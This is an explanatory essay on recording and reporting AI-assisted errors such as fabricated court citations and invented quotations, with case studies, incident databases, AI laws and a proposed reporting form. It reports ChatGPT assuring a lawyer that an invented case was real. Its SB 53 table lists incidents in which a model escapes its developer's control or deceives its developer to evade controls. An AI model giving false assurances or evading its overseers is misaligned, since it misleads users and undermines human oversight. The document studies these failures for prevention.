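Awards can be substantial when a lawyer does find an error. In *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon appeals court ordered just over $8,000 in fees, including the cost of responding to the faulty brief. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports an award of nearly $39,000 to lawyers who uncovered AI fabrications, in what appears to be the *Flycatcher* case. The judge noted that the lawyer ordered to pay had given those lawyers "the runaround" when they tried to collect.

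If opponents check filings more, errors are more likely to be exposed, which gives lawyers more reason to report their own. But judges could discourage private warnings if they read *Noland* strictly. Suppose Hillary phones Hal to warn him, he corrects the brief the next day, and the court then refuses to award her fees because she never alerted it. Next time she will write to the judge first. Judges can avoid this by accepting a documented private warning in place of an alert to the court. In both *Flycatcher* and *Support Community v. MPH International*, lawyers who had first warned their opponents privately still won either a right to fees or permission to seek them.

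Unlike lawyers, journalists and academics have no opponent who is entitled to see their work before a decision and may be paid for finding errors in it. They depend on readers, misquoted sources and volunteers to find errors, and some of these people fear retaliation. In journalism and academia, protecting people who report others' errors may therefore matter as much as protecting people who report their own.

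### Confidential schemes that already exist

Many American state bars run ethics hotlines that lawyers can call in confidence. A lawyer who finds a fake case in last week's brief can ask what the rules require and prepare a correction before anyone else notices. But the hotlines are meant to advise the caller, not to work out why errors happen or warn other firms.

Malpractice insurers have a stronger reason to collect that information, because they pay when errors lead to claims. Their policies typically allow or require lawyers to report a mistake that might lead to a claim, and a lawyer who reports too late can lose cover. Lawyers therefore have a financial reason to report early to someone other than a judge. An insurer with thousands of policyholders could also notice if one drafting tool kept replacing real citations with invented ones. It would hear much less about near misses, because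 a fake case caught before filing harms no client and some lawyers would worry about higher premiums.

In newsrooms, the closest model for protected reporting is a review that focuses on how an error got through. Chicago Public Media and The Martello Journal both published such accounts, but only after someone else had pointed out the errors. Editors could hold the same review privately when a copy editor catches an invented quotation before publication. Because editors decide whether the reporter keeps the job, their promise not to punish a first honest report would protect the reporter more than a judge's similar promise would protect a lawyer. A judge can't bind the lawyer's clients or licensing body.

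Some journals, including those of the JAMA Network, use *retract and replace* for honest errors that run through a paper whose science is still sound. They withdraw the faulty version and publish a corrected one with an explanation. This would suit a study with real data and a few invented references, provided the authors checked all the others, but not a literature review that relied on fake studies for its conclusions. Authors who expect a replacement instead of just a retraction have more reason to report their errors, and readers get a usable paper.

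The closest models for a profession-wide scheme come from engineering and railways. In Britain, a scheme called CROSS takes confidential reports about the safety of buildings and other structures, removes identifying details and publishes the lessons with comments from experts. Like lawyers, structural engineers have clients, sign their work and can be sued over it. CROSS can't waive penalties, so engineers who report to it don't get the immunity that pilots get. NASA also handles reports of close calls from American railway staff, and participating railways go further than CROSS by agreeing not to discipline people for most of the events they report.

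A scheme like CROSS for lawyers would face two extra problems. Lawyers must keep their clients' information secret, so even a confidential report would need the client's consent or have to leave out anything that could identify the matter. Law firms also have no equivalent of the American patient safety law, which stops a patient's lawyer from obtaining a hospital's reports, so a client suing over a lost case might demand the lawyer's account of what went wrong. Until a legislature changed that, the scheme would be safest if it destroyed names quickly, as NASA does.

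### Is an unchecked citation ever an honest mistake?

Many judges would object to protecting reports of fake citations, because reading a case before citing it is one of a lawyer's most basic tasks. The California judges in *Noland* called it "a fundamental duty". LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the judges in *Whiting* took the same view of any citation a lawyer had not personally read and verified, whether or not AI produced it. On this view, a lawyer who pastes in a case without opening it is like the pilot who decides not to look at an instrument. LawNext also puts the *Whiting* fines at $15,000 each, which supports Vaquill AI's figure over Dinsmore's.

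The objection is right about many lawyers in 2026. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases and has time to check the citations, but files the brief without checking them, has taken an obvious risk with other people's money. The FAA wouldn't waive a pilot's penalty for a comparable choice, and a court has no better reason to waive the lawyer's.

But fake citations reach courts in other ways. Cranford trusted a senior colleague's additions. Another lawyer may search a free database for a case, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the citation is genuine because the database lacks many real cases. A third may check a draft carefully and then ask a chatbot to shorten it, without realising that the tool has rewritten a quotation. Artigliere and Hamilton argue that missing a step isn't corrupt just because the remedy is simple. They quote a federal judge in Texas who thinks that missing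 an AI error is "not wholly different" from missing one made by a first-year lawyer.

*Torres Campos* also suggests that people who are not reckless can skip the check. Two opposing lawyers and a judge all let the same two cases through. All three may deserve criticism, but they had different interests and still missed the same error, so other courts have good reason to ask how routine orders get signed.

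The better argument for protected reporting applies even when the lawyer is at fault. If the law treated a confidential account of the error like a hospital's safety report, the account couldn't be used as evidence, but the lawyer would still have to correct the brief, tell the client, pay the opponent for the wasted time and face any fine. An account of a missed check can be just as useful to another firm when the person who wrote it was careless.

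This arrangement would also address Manasco's worry about tempting lawyers to take risks, since a lawyer who filed a fake case would face the same penalty with or without the report. A court that also wanted lawyers to reveal undiscovered fakes would have to offer a further incentive, such as a promise not to refer a lawyer to the bar for a first error that they corrected before anyone noticed. That promise would not leave the opponent worse off, because the lawyer would still have to pay for any work the fake case had caused.

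## What should a database of AI-assisted errors collect?

To help people prevent AI-assisted errors, a database would have to record how each error happened, which checks people made and who caught it. Existing collections contain little of this because their compilers rely on court rulings and news stories written for other purposes.

### Where existing collections get their entries

Charlotin has the fullest list of court cases. He normally includes a case only if the judge discussed the use of AI more than in passing, but he makes occasional exceptions, such as a 2023 dispute in Manchester that he found in the *Law Society Gazette* and that had no formal ruling. Readers can also send him cases. Each row gives the court, the date, the type of party, the tool, the kind of error and the outcome, and many rows have a written summary. The summary for *Mata* mentions the law firm's limited research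 subscription. But the database has no column for causes, so a researcher who wants to know how many other lawyers had the same problem would have to read every summary.

The legal publishers Westlaw and Lexis put warnings on decisions that discuss suspected AI fabrications. In June 2026 the UNC Law Library set their totals for American courts beside Charlotin's:

| List | Federal cases | State cases | Total |
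|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

Charlotin's list had a third more cases than Westlaw's, and most of the difference came from state courts. So even for errors that judges have written about, at least two of the three lists are missing many cases.

Other collections cover AI failures of every kind, from car crashes to fake quotations. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes the AI Incident Database (AIID), which McGregor modelled partly on aviation's accident databases. He wanted product managers and engineers to be able to look up what had gone wrong with similar systems. Anyone can submit a link to a published report, and editors decide whether to add it. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton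 and colleagues, 2024), the editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The database can therefore include near misses, such as self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights, but only after someone has made them public.

The AIID's main counterpart is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Both take their entries mainly from news and trade media, as Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights*. AIAAIC's definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), requires an event "that becomes public", which rules out an invented quotation that a copy editor quietly deletes.

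The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents Monitor that follows the news in real time. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains that the OECD chooses reputable outlets partly by their web traffic and planned to add public submissions later. A retraction notice in a small pharmacology journal would probably not appear in such a monitor unless a larger outlet wrote about it.

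Relying on volunteers and the press also narrows what these collections cover. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's 657 incidents by May 2024. It also found that the AIID and AIAAIC shared only six data fields. The AIID had no field for the sector, and AIAAIC had none for the people harmed. The two collections may also have different criteria for inclusion. AIAAIC has an entry on scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions, but Agarwal and Nene think this would not count as an AI incident under the OECD's definition.

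The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Report a problem you've found with AI & legal help* is an exception, because it lets people report an invented case without waiting for a judge or journalist to notice it. It collects chatbots' wrong answers, but it isn't designed to find out why a lawyer believed one and put it in a brief.

### What the entries leave out

Most entries in Charlotin's database don't name the AI tool. In October 2026 Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers and found the tool listed as "Implied" in 321 and "Unidentified" in 145. The tool was named in 117 entries, or 20%.

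"Implied" seems to mean that the judge inferred AI use from the error itself. In one such row, from a Georgia bankruptcy case, Charlotin records that the judge couldn't find a case the debtor had cited and thought it might be an AI hallucination. That is a reasonable guess, but people also misremember and miscopy citations. A database meant to support claims about AI should separate errors that someone has traced to a tool from errors that only look like AI's work.

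The gap may be growing, since a year earlier Pfefferkorn found a named tool in 34 of her 114 cases (30%). She read the court orders, whereas Vaquill counted entries in a spreadsheet, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, judges may be less curious about the tool now that fake citations are familiar.

Among the 117 entries that named a tool, about 57 involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 involved Claude, and 30 to 40 involved products sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear most often only because more lawyers use it.

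The database doesn't record the size of the firm either. Pfefferkorn looked it up on firms' websites and in directories, and sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone. She also removed three of the 117 cases she downloaded, because one was a duplicate and two involved people representing themselves. An error rate of under 3% is good for a list that depends so heavily on one person, but it shows that the entries in such a database need to be checked.

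Charlotin's database has no columns for workload or for the checks a lawyer attempted. Some rulings include this information, usually because the lawyer offered it as an excuse.

The lack of near misses is probably the largest gap. Suppose lawyers prepare 1,000 briefs with AI-supplied citations, and 220 (the 22% estimated earlier) contain a fake case. If the lawyers' own checks catch 95% of those (an assumption), they will have 209 near misses and file 11 faulty briefs. If each faulty brief has a 10% chance of exposure, about one will lead to a ruling. Studying that ruling can show how one check failed, but not how lawyers caught the errors in the 209 near misses.

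Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used system for doing so.

### Do the new AI laws require anyone to report a fake citation?

Governments have started to make AI companies report serious incidents, but a brief with fake citations would normally fall below the legal thresholds.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act applies to companies that provide *high-risk* AI systems, a category the Act defines by what the system is for. They must report a "serious incident", which means one that leads to any of the following:

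- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the reporting deadline is two days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for most other incidents. The Act's original timetable applied this duty, set out in Article 73, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems.

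If a lawyer in Dublin filed a brief citing six cases invented by a general-purpose chatbot, the chatbot's provider would have no duty to report the error under Article 73. The Act's high-risk list includes systems meant to help judges research and apply the law, but not ordinary chatbots that lawyers use for research. Even if the list did cover them, the error would have caused no deaths, and a few thousand euros in wasted legal fees would be hard to describe as serious harm to property.

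However, if a court used a high-risk system to draft an asylum ruling, and a family lost the right to stay in the country because the system invented a precedent, a regulator might treat the error as a breach of fundamental rights.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, has an even higher threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

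| Incident under SB 53 | Would a brief with fake citations count? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, resulting in death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | No |

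ChatGPT assured Schwartz that *Varghese* was a real case, but it misled a user rather than its developer, and the error posed no catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition.

I don't think legislators should lower these thresholds to include fake citations. Paeth and colleagues observe that when millions of people use a chatbot, even a small hallucination rate can affect thousands of them. An emergency office that received a report of every such case would have trouble finding the real emergencies. The AI company is also the wrong source for these reports, since it usually can't tell whether a lawyer deleted an invented case or filed it.

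### Three proposed reporting forms

Perset and colleagues took 88 possible questions from four frameworks and cut them to 29. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity of the incident and the type of harm. The system's name and version are optional, which helps members of the public who don't know which system a company used. But lawyers and reporters nearly always know which tool they opened, and leaving these fields optional in a database of professional errors would probably reproduce the gap in Charlotin's database.

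The OECD form's question about the AI system's role is more useful. Its answers include overreliance and user error, and people can choose more than one. A doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggestion without proper oversight is an example of overreliance, and Schwartz's case is similar. The case of Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter, is closer to user error because he mistook the tool's paraphrase for a quotation. Better checking habits could help with both problems, but a clear label on paraphrased text would have helped only Edwards.

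In *AI Incidents*, a paper for the Georgetown research centre CSET, Dixon and Frase (2025) set out the components of a compulsory reporting system. They separate technical causes from human ones and ask which safeguards and policies were already in place. A report on *Johnson v. Dunn* would show that Butler Snow's policy required permission for AI research and that the error happened anyway. Dixon and Frase also propose an independent agency to investigate incidents, because the person who reports one often doesn't know its cause.

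Dixon and Frase would require near misses to be reported too. That could work for self-driving cars, which keep logs that an inspector can examine, but it would be very hard to enforce against a lawyer who deletes a fake case and tells nobody. Compulsory reporting makes more sense for sanctions and retractions, which already leave a public record, while reports of near misses will have to be voluntary.

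Sidhu and colleagues designed their form for people who don't yet have all the facts. Someone can file an initial report, follow-ups and a final report, marking dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. This would suit a lawyer who finds a fake citation on Monday but doesn't learn until Thursday that an assistant had used a chatbot.

Other parts of their form fit professional work less well. It requires the reporter's full name, which could discourage self-reports. It also treats an incident as over when the system returns to normal functioning. A chatbot that invents a court case may have been functioning normally, so the date someone corrected the brief would be more informative.

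All three forms have to cover everything from medical scanners to traffic systems, so they understandably include little about how professionals check documents. None has a separate question about which checks the user made, who caught the error, or how much similar work the tool had helped with.

### A form for lawyers, journalists and academics

The form below borrows from all three proposals and adds the missing questions.

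| Field | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Product, type of account and date of use, plus the version if known | Lets the maker identify the model and test a fix |
| Task | Finding sources, drafting, summarising, shortening or formatting | Shows which uses need a warning or a different tool |
| How the error arose | What the user gave the tool, what it produced and how that got into the work | Separates inventions from misread paraphrases and errors added during editing |
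| Working conditions | Size of the organisation, deadline, workload and staffing | Tests whether small offices and overworked people make more errors |
| Checks made or skipped | Each check, who made it and what it found | Shows which checks fail and which people leave out |
| Who caught it and when | Author, colleague, software, editor, opponent, judge or reader, and the stage the work had reached | Separates near misses from published errors and shows which checks succeed |
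| Harm | Money, wasted time, delay, and anyone misled or misquoted | Helps people decide which errors to tackle first |
| Correction | What changed, when, and who was told | Shows whether the error is still circulating and whether the organisation changed its methods |
| Denominator | Number of similar AI-assisted pieces of work in the same period | Turns a count of errors into a rate |

The database should collect the date of each error, because few users know which version of a model they were using. Companies often update their products without much notice, but the maker can look up which version was running on a given date. The date also helps readers judge whether an old report is still relevant, since an error made with GPT-5.1 may not recur with GPT-6. Reports of errors caused by bad office habits can stay relevant through several models.

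The form's question about checks should list each one separately. Searching for a case name catches an invented case but not a false quotation from a real one, while reading the cited page catches both. If the form only asked "Did you verify the citations?", a lawyer who had only searched for the case names and one who had read every cited page could both truthfully answer yes.

Recording the stage an error had reached also avoids an argument about what counts as a near miss. Dixon and Frase define a near miss as harm avoided by luck or interception. On that definition, a fake case that a judge spots before ruling might count as a near miss, even though the opponent has already paid a lawyer to answer the brief that cited it. If the form records that the brief had been filed, researchers can classify the error however they like.

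A person who reports an error usually can't supply the denominator, which is how many times people used the tool. But a law firm could count its AI-assisted briefs every three months, and a newspaper could count its AI-assisted articles. Suppose the database receives 30 reports about one research tool, which firms used for 60,000 briefs, and ten about another, which they used for 5,000. The first tool has more reports but a lower rate, 0.5 per thousand briefs compared with 2. The second tool still might not be less accurate, because its users may just be more willing to report errors.

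Filling in all nine fields would take time, and many nurses gave long forms as a reason for not reporting. I would require only the task, how the error arose and who caught it, and accept "unknown" as an answer in any field. The other fields could be filled in at a follow-up.

### Filling in the form for *United States v. Farris*

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) provides unusually good information about an error but still leaves important parts of the form blank. Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer, represented John Farris, who was appealing a longer sentence for his leading role in drug trafficking. The judges first suspected AI because the file containing Howe's main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform. They then found three quotations that didn't appear in the sources cited. Howe had repeated two of the quotations in his reply brief.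 He had also cited one decision as reversing a sentence increase that it had upheld.

| Field | What the ruling gives | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | CoCounsel, which Howe's office acquired in August 2025 | Version and dates of use |
| Task | First drafts of two appeal briefs, based on uploaded court documents | The instructions given to the tool |
| How the error arose | AI invented three quotations and misdescribed two real cases, and Howe filed them | Why the tool invented them |
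| Working conditions | A staff member made the first draft; Howe hadn't used CoCounsel for an appeal brief before and didn't know it well | Firm size, workload, deadline and the staff member's training |
| Checks made or skipped | Howe edited the main draft for six hours but didn't adequately verify it | Which citations anyone looked up, if any |
| Who caught it and when | The judges, while reviewing the filed briefs | Whether the government's lawyers had noticed |
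| Harm | The judges' time, and a delay to Farris's appeal | Cost and length of the delay |
| Correction | Howe admitted the errors; the court replaced him and ordered new briefs | Whether his office changed how it checks its work |
| Denominator | Howe said he had used no AI for his earlier filings in the case | Number of citations in the two briefs and of other AI-assisted work by his office |

Searching for each authority's name wouldn't have caught the errors, because all the authorities were real. Banning ChatGPT but allowing specialist tools, a policy Vaquill warns against, wouldn't have prevented them either.

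The most useful missing information is why CoCounsel, whose maker has a huge database of real cases, produced quotations that don't appear in them. It may have turned a paraphrase into a quotation while drafting, or invented the words without consulting the source. Its maker could investigate if it had the date, the instructions CoCounsel was given and a saved copy of the first draft. The judges had no particular reason to ask for these, since they were deciding what to do about Howe.

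They did ask four useful questions: who wrote the briefs, whether anyone used generative AI, how Howe checked the citations, and whether he had used AI in the lower court. Without the answers, the ruling would probably have filled in less of the form. Other judges could ask the same questions in their orders to show cause and add three more: which tool the lawyer used, what it was asked to do, and how many other filings the lawyer had prepared the same way. That would improve the public record with almost no extra work. But a lawyer who answers under threat of sanctions still has reason to leave out embarrassing details.

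### A public register and a confidential channel

The simplest way to get both accountability and candid explanations is to keep two collections with different rules. One would be a public register of court rulings, retractions and published corrections. The other would take confidential self-reports and near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists a reporting system's goal among seven things its designers should consider. Here, the goals of accountability and candor conflict, because a client choosing a lawyer may want to know about past sanctions, while a lawyer deciding whether to report a near miss wants to be sure clients will never hear of it.

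The public register can keep names because they are already public, but it should label each fake citation as invented and avoid linking it to anything. When Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his ruling in *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded its full text and linked the citations inside it, some of which led to other fake cases. They fixed this within days by turning the opinion into an image and adding warnings. A register full of searchable fake citations could mislead researchers and chatbots in the same way.

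The confidential channel needs a host trusted by the people who report errors. A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would have a US federal agency, probably the National Institute of Standards and Technology, run a national AI incident hub and promise confidentiality. That might suit AI companies, but it would be a poor fit for someone like Howe, who represented a client against the federal government. A university or an independent charity would be a better host for lawyers, and for journalists who investigate the government.

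### Removing names is not enough

Suppose Howe had sent a confidential report and the staff had deleted his name, Farris's and the court's. They might publish a record listing an appeal against a drug sentence, a court-appointed lawyer, CoCounsel and three invented quotations. Anyone who had read the ruling would recognise the case at once. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can often recover identities from data that an organisation has tried to anonymise. Identifying lawyers would take no special skill, because court filings are public and Charlotin's spreadsheet is free to download.

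One protection is to publish a combination of details only when several reports share it. With a minimum of five, the channel could publish a total for a tool with six reports, but it usually couldn't break that down by state or area of law because most of the smaller groups would contain only one or two reports. This limit would matter in practice, since Vaquill found only six American entries involving lawyers that mentioned Microsoft's Copilot.

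Withholding details might keep a rare error hidden when it most needs attention. The staff could address this by publishing a general warning, for example that a research tool has attributed invented quotations to real cases, and sending the tool's name only to its maker. They could publish much more detail about near misses, because these leave no public filing.

A promise of confidentiality also doesn't stop a court from demanding the reports, so the staff would need to delete each reporter's identity soon after an analyst has asked any questions. To still allow the follow-up reports that Sidhu and colleagues recommend, the staff could give each reporter a random code for adding information later or reading a reply, and keep no list connecting codes to people. A subpoena could still reach the lawyer's own emails and drafts, just as a patient can still obtain a medical chart. Reporters need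 to know this before they write anything.

Another way to make reporting safer, suggested in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), is to let people disclose a problem without first deciding that it is an "incident". The paper says that authorities could waive penalties for people who disclose problems this way. A lawyer could then report a suspicious citation before finding out whether it was fake.

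### False reports and replies from tool makers

Confidentiality also makes it easier to lie. A company could submit reports of made-up failures to damage a competitor, and could use a chatbot to write hundreds of convincing ones. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that people could flood a reporting system to distract regulators from real incidents, and suggests that tying reports to verified identities could help.

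The channel could verify identities without keeping them. Before deleting the name, an analyst could check that the reporter is a licensed lawyer, a working journalist or a published academic, and ask for the tool's output with any client information removed. The analyst would then mark the report as confirmed or unconfirmed, and only confirmed reports would count towards the published totals. The totals would leave out reports from some honest people who hadn't saved the output, but those reports could still alert analysts to a new problem.

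Self-serving reports will be more common than invented ones. Crabill blamed an intern for his fake cases, and a confidential reporter might blame an assistant or the software. Analysts can reduce this problem by asking reporters what they saw separately from what they think caused the error.

Tool makers need these reports because they can't find every failure themselves. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for reporting systems like those in health care, partly because many AI risks depend on context and may appear only after release. Companies' automated monitoring also misses many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in the companies' own services, and an invented case is harder for a company to notice because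 the chatbot has answered promptly and nothing has crashed.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that no existing system commits companies or governments to respond to the reports it receives. The channel could send the AI's maker the date, the task and the steps to reproduce the error (the OECD form already has an optional question about these steps). It could then publish whether the maker replied and what the maker changed. Whoever filed the report could use their code to read the reply. Over half the nurses in the survey of unreported exposures said that hearing what came of their reports would help, and lawyers may feel the same.

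Makers of AI tools will be more likely to act on a pattern than on separate complaints. McGregor and colleagues propose grouping repeated incidents as *variants* of one entry if they share the same system, cause and type of harm. If 300 lawyers reported that a tool alters quotations when it shortens a draft, its maker would receive one entry with 300 reports. An engineer could test a single fix, and later reports would show whether it worked.

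The maker also has the best denominator for an error rate, since it can estimate how often people asked the tool to shorten a legal document. It may not want to publish a number that makes its product look unreliable. But large law firms and publishers spend a lot on these tools, and could refuse to renew their contracts unless the maker provides the number.
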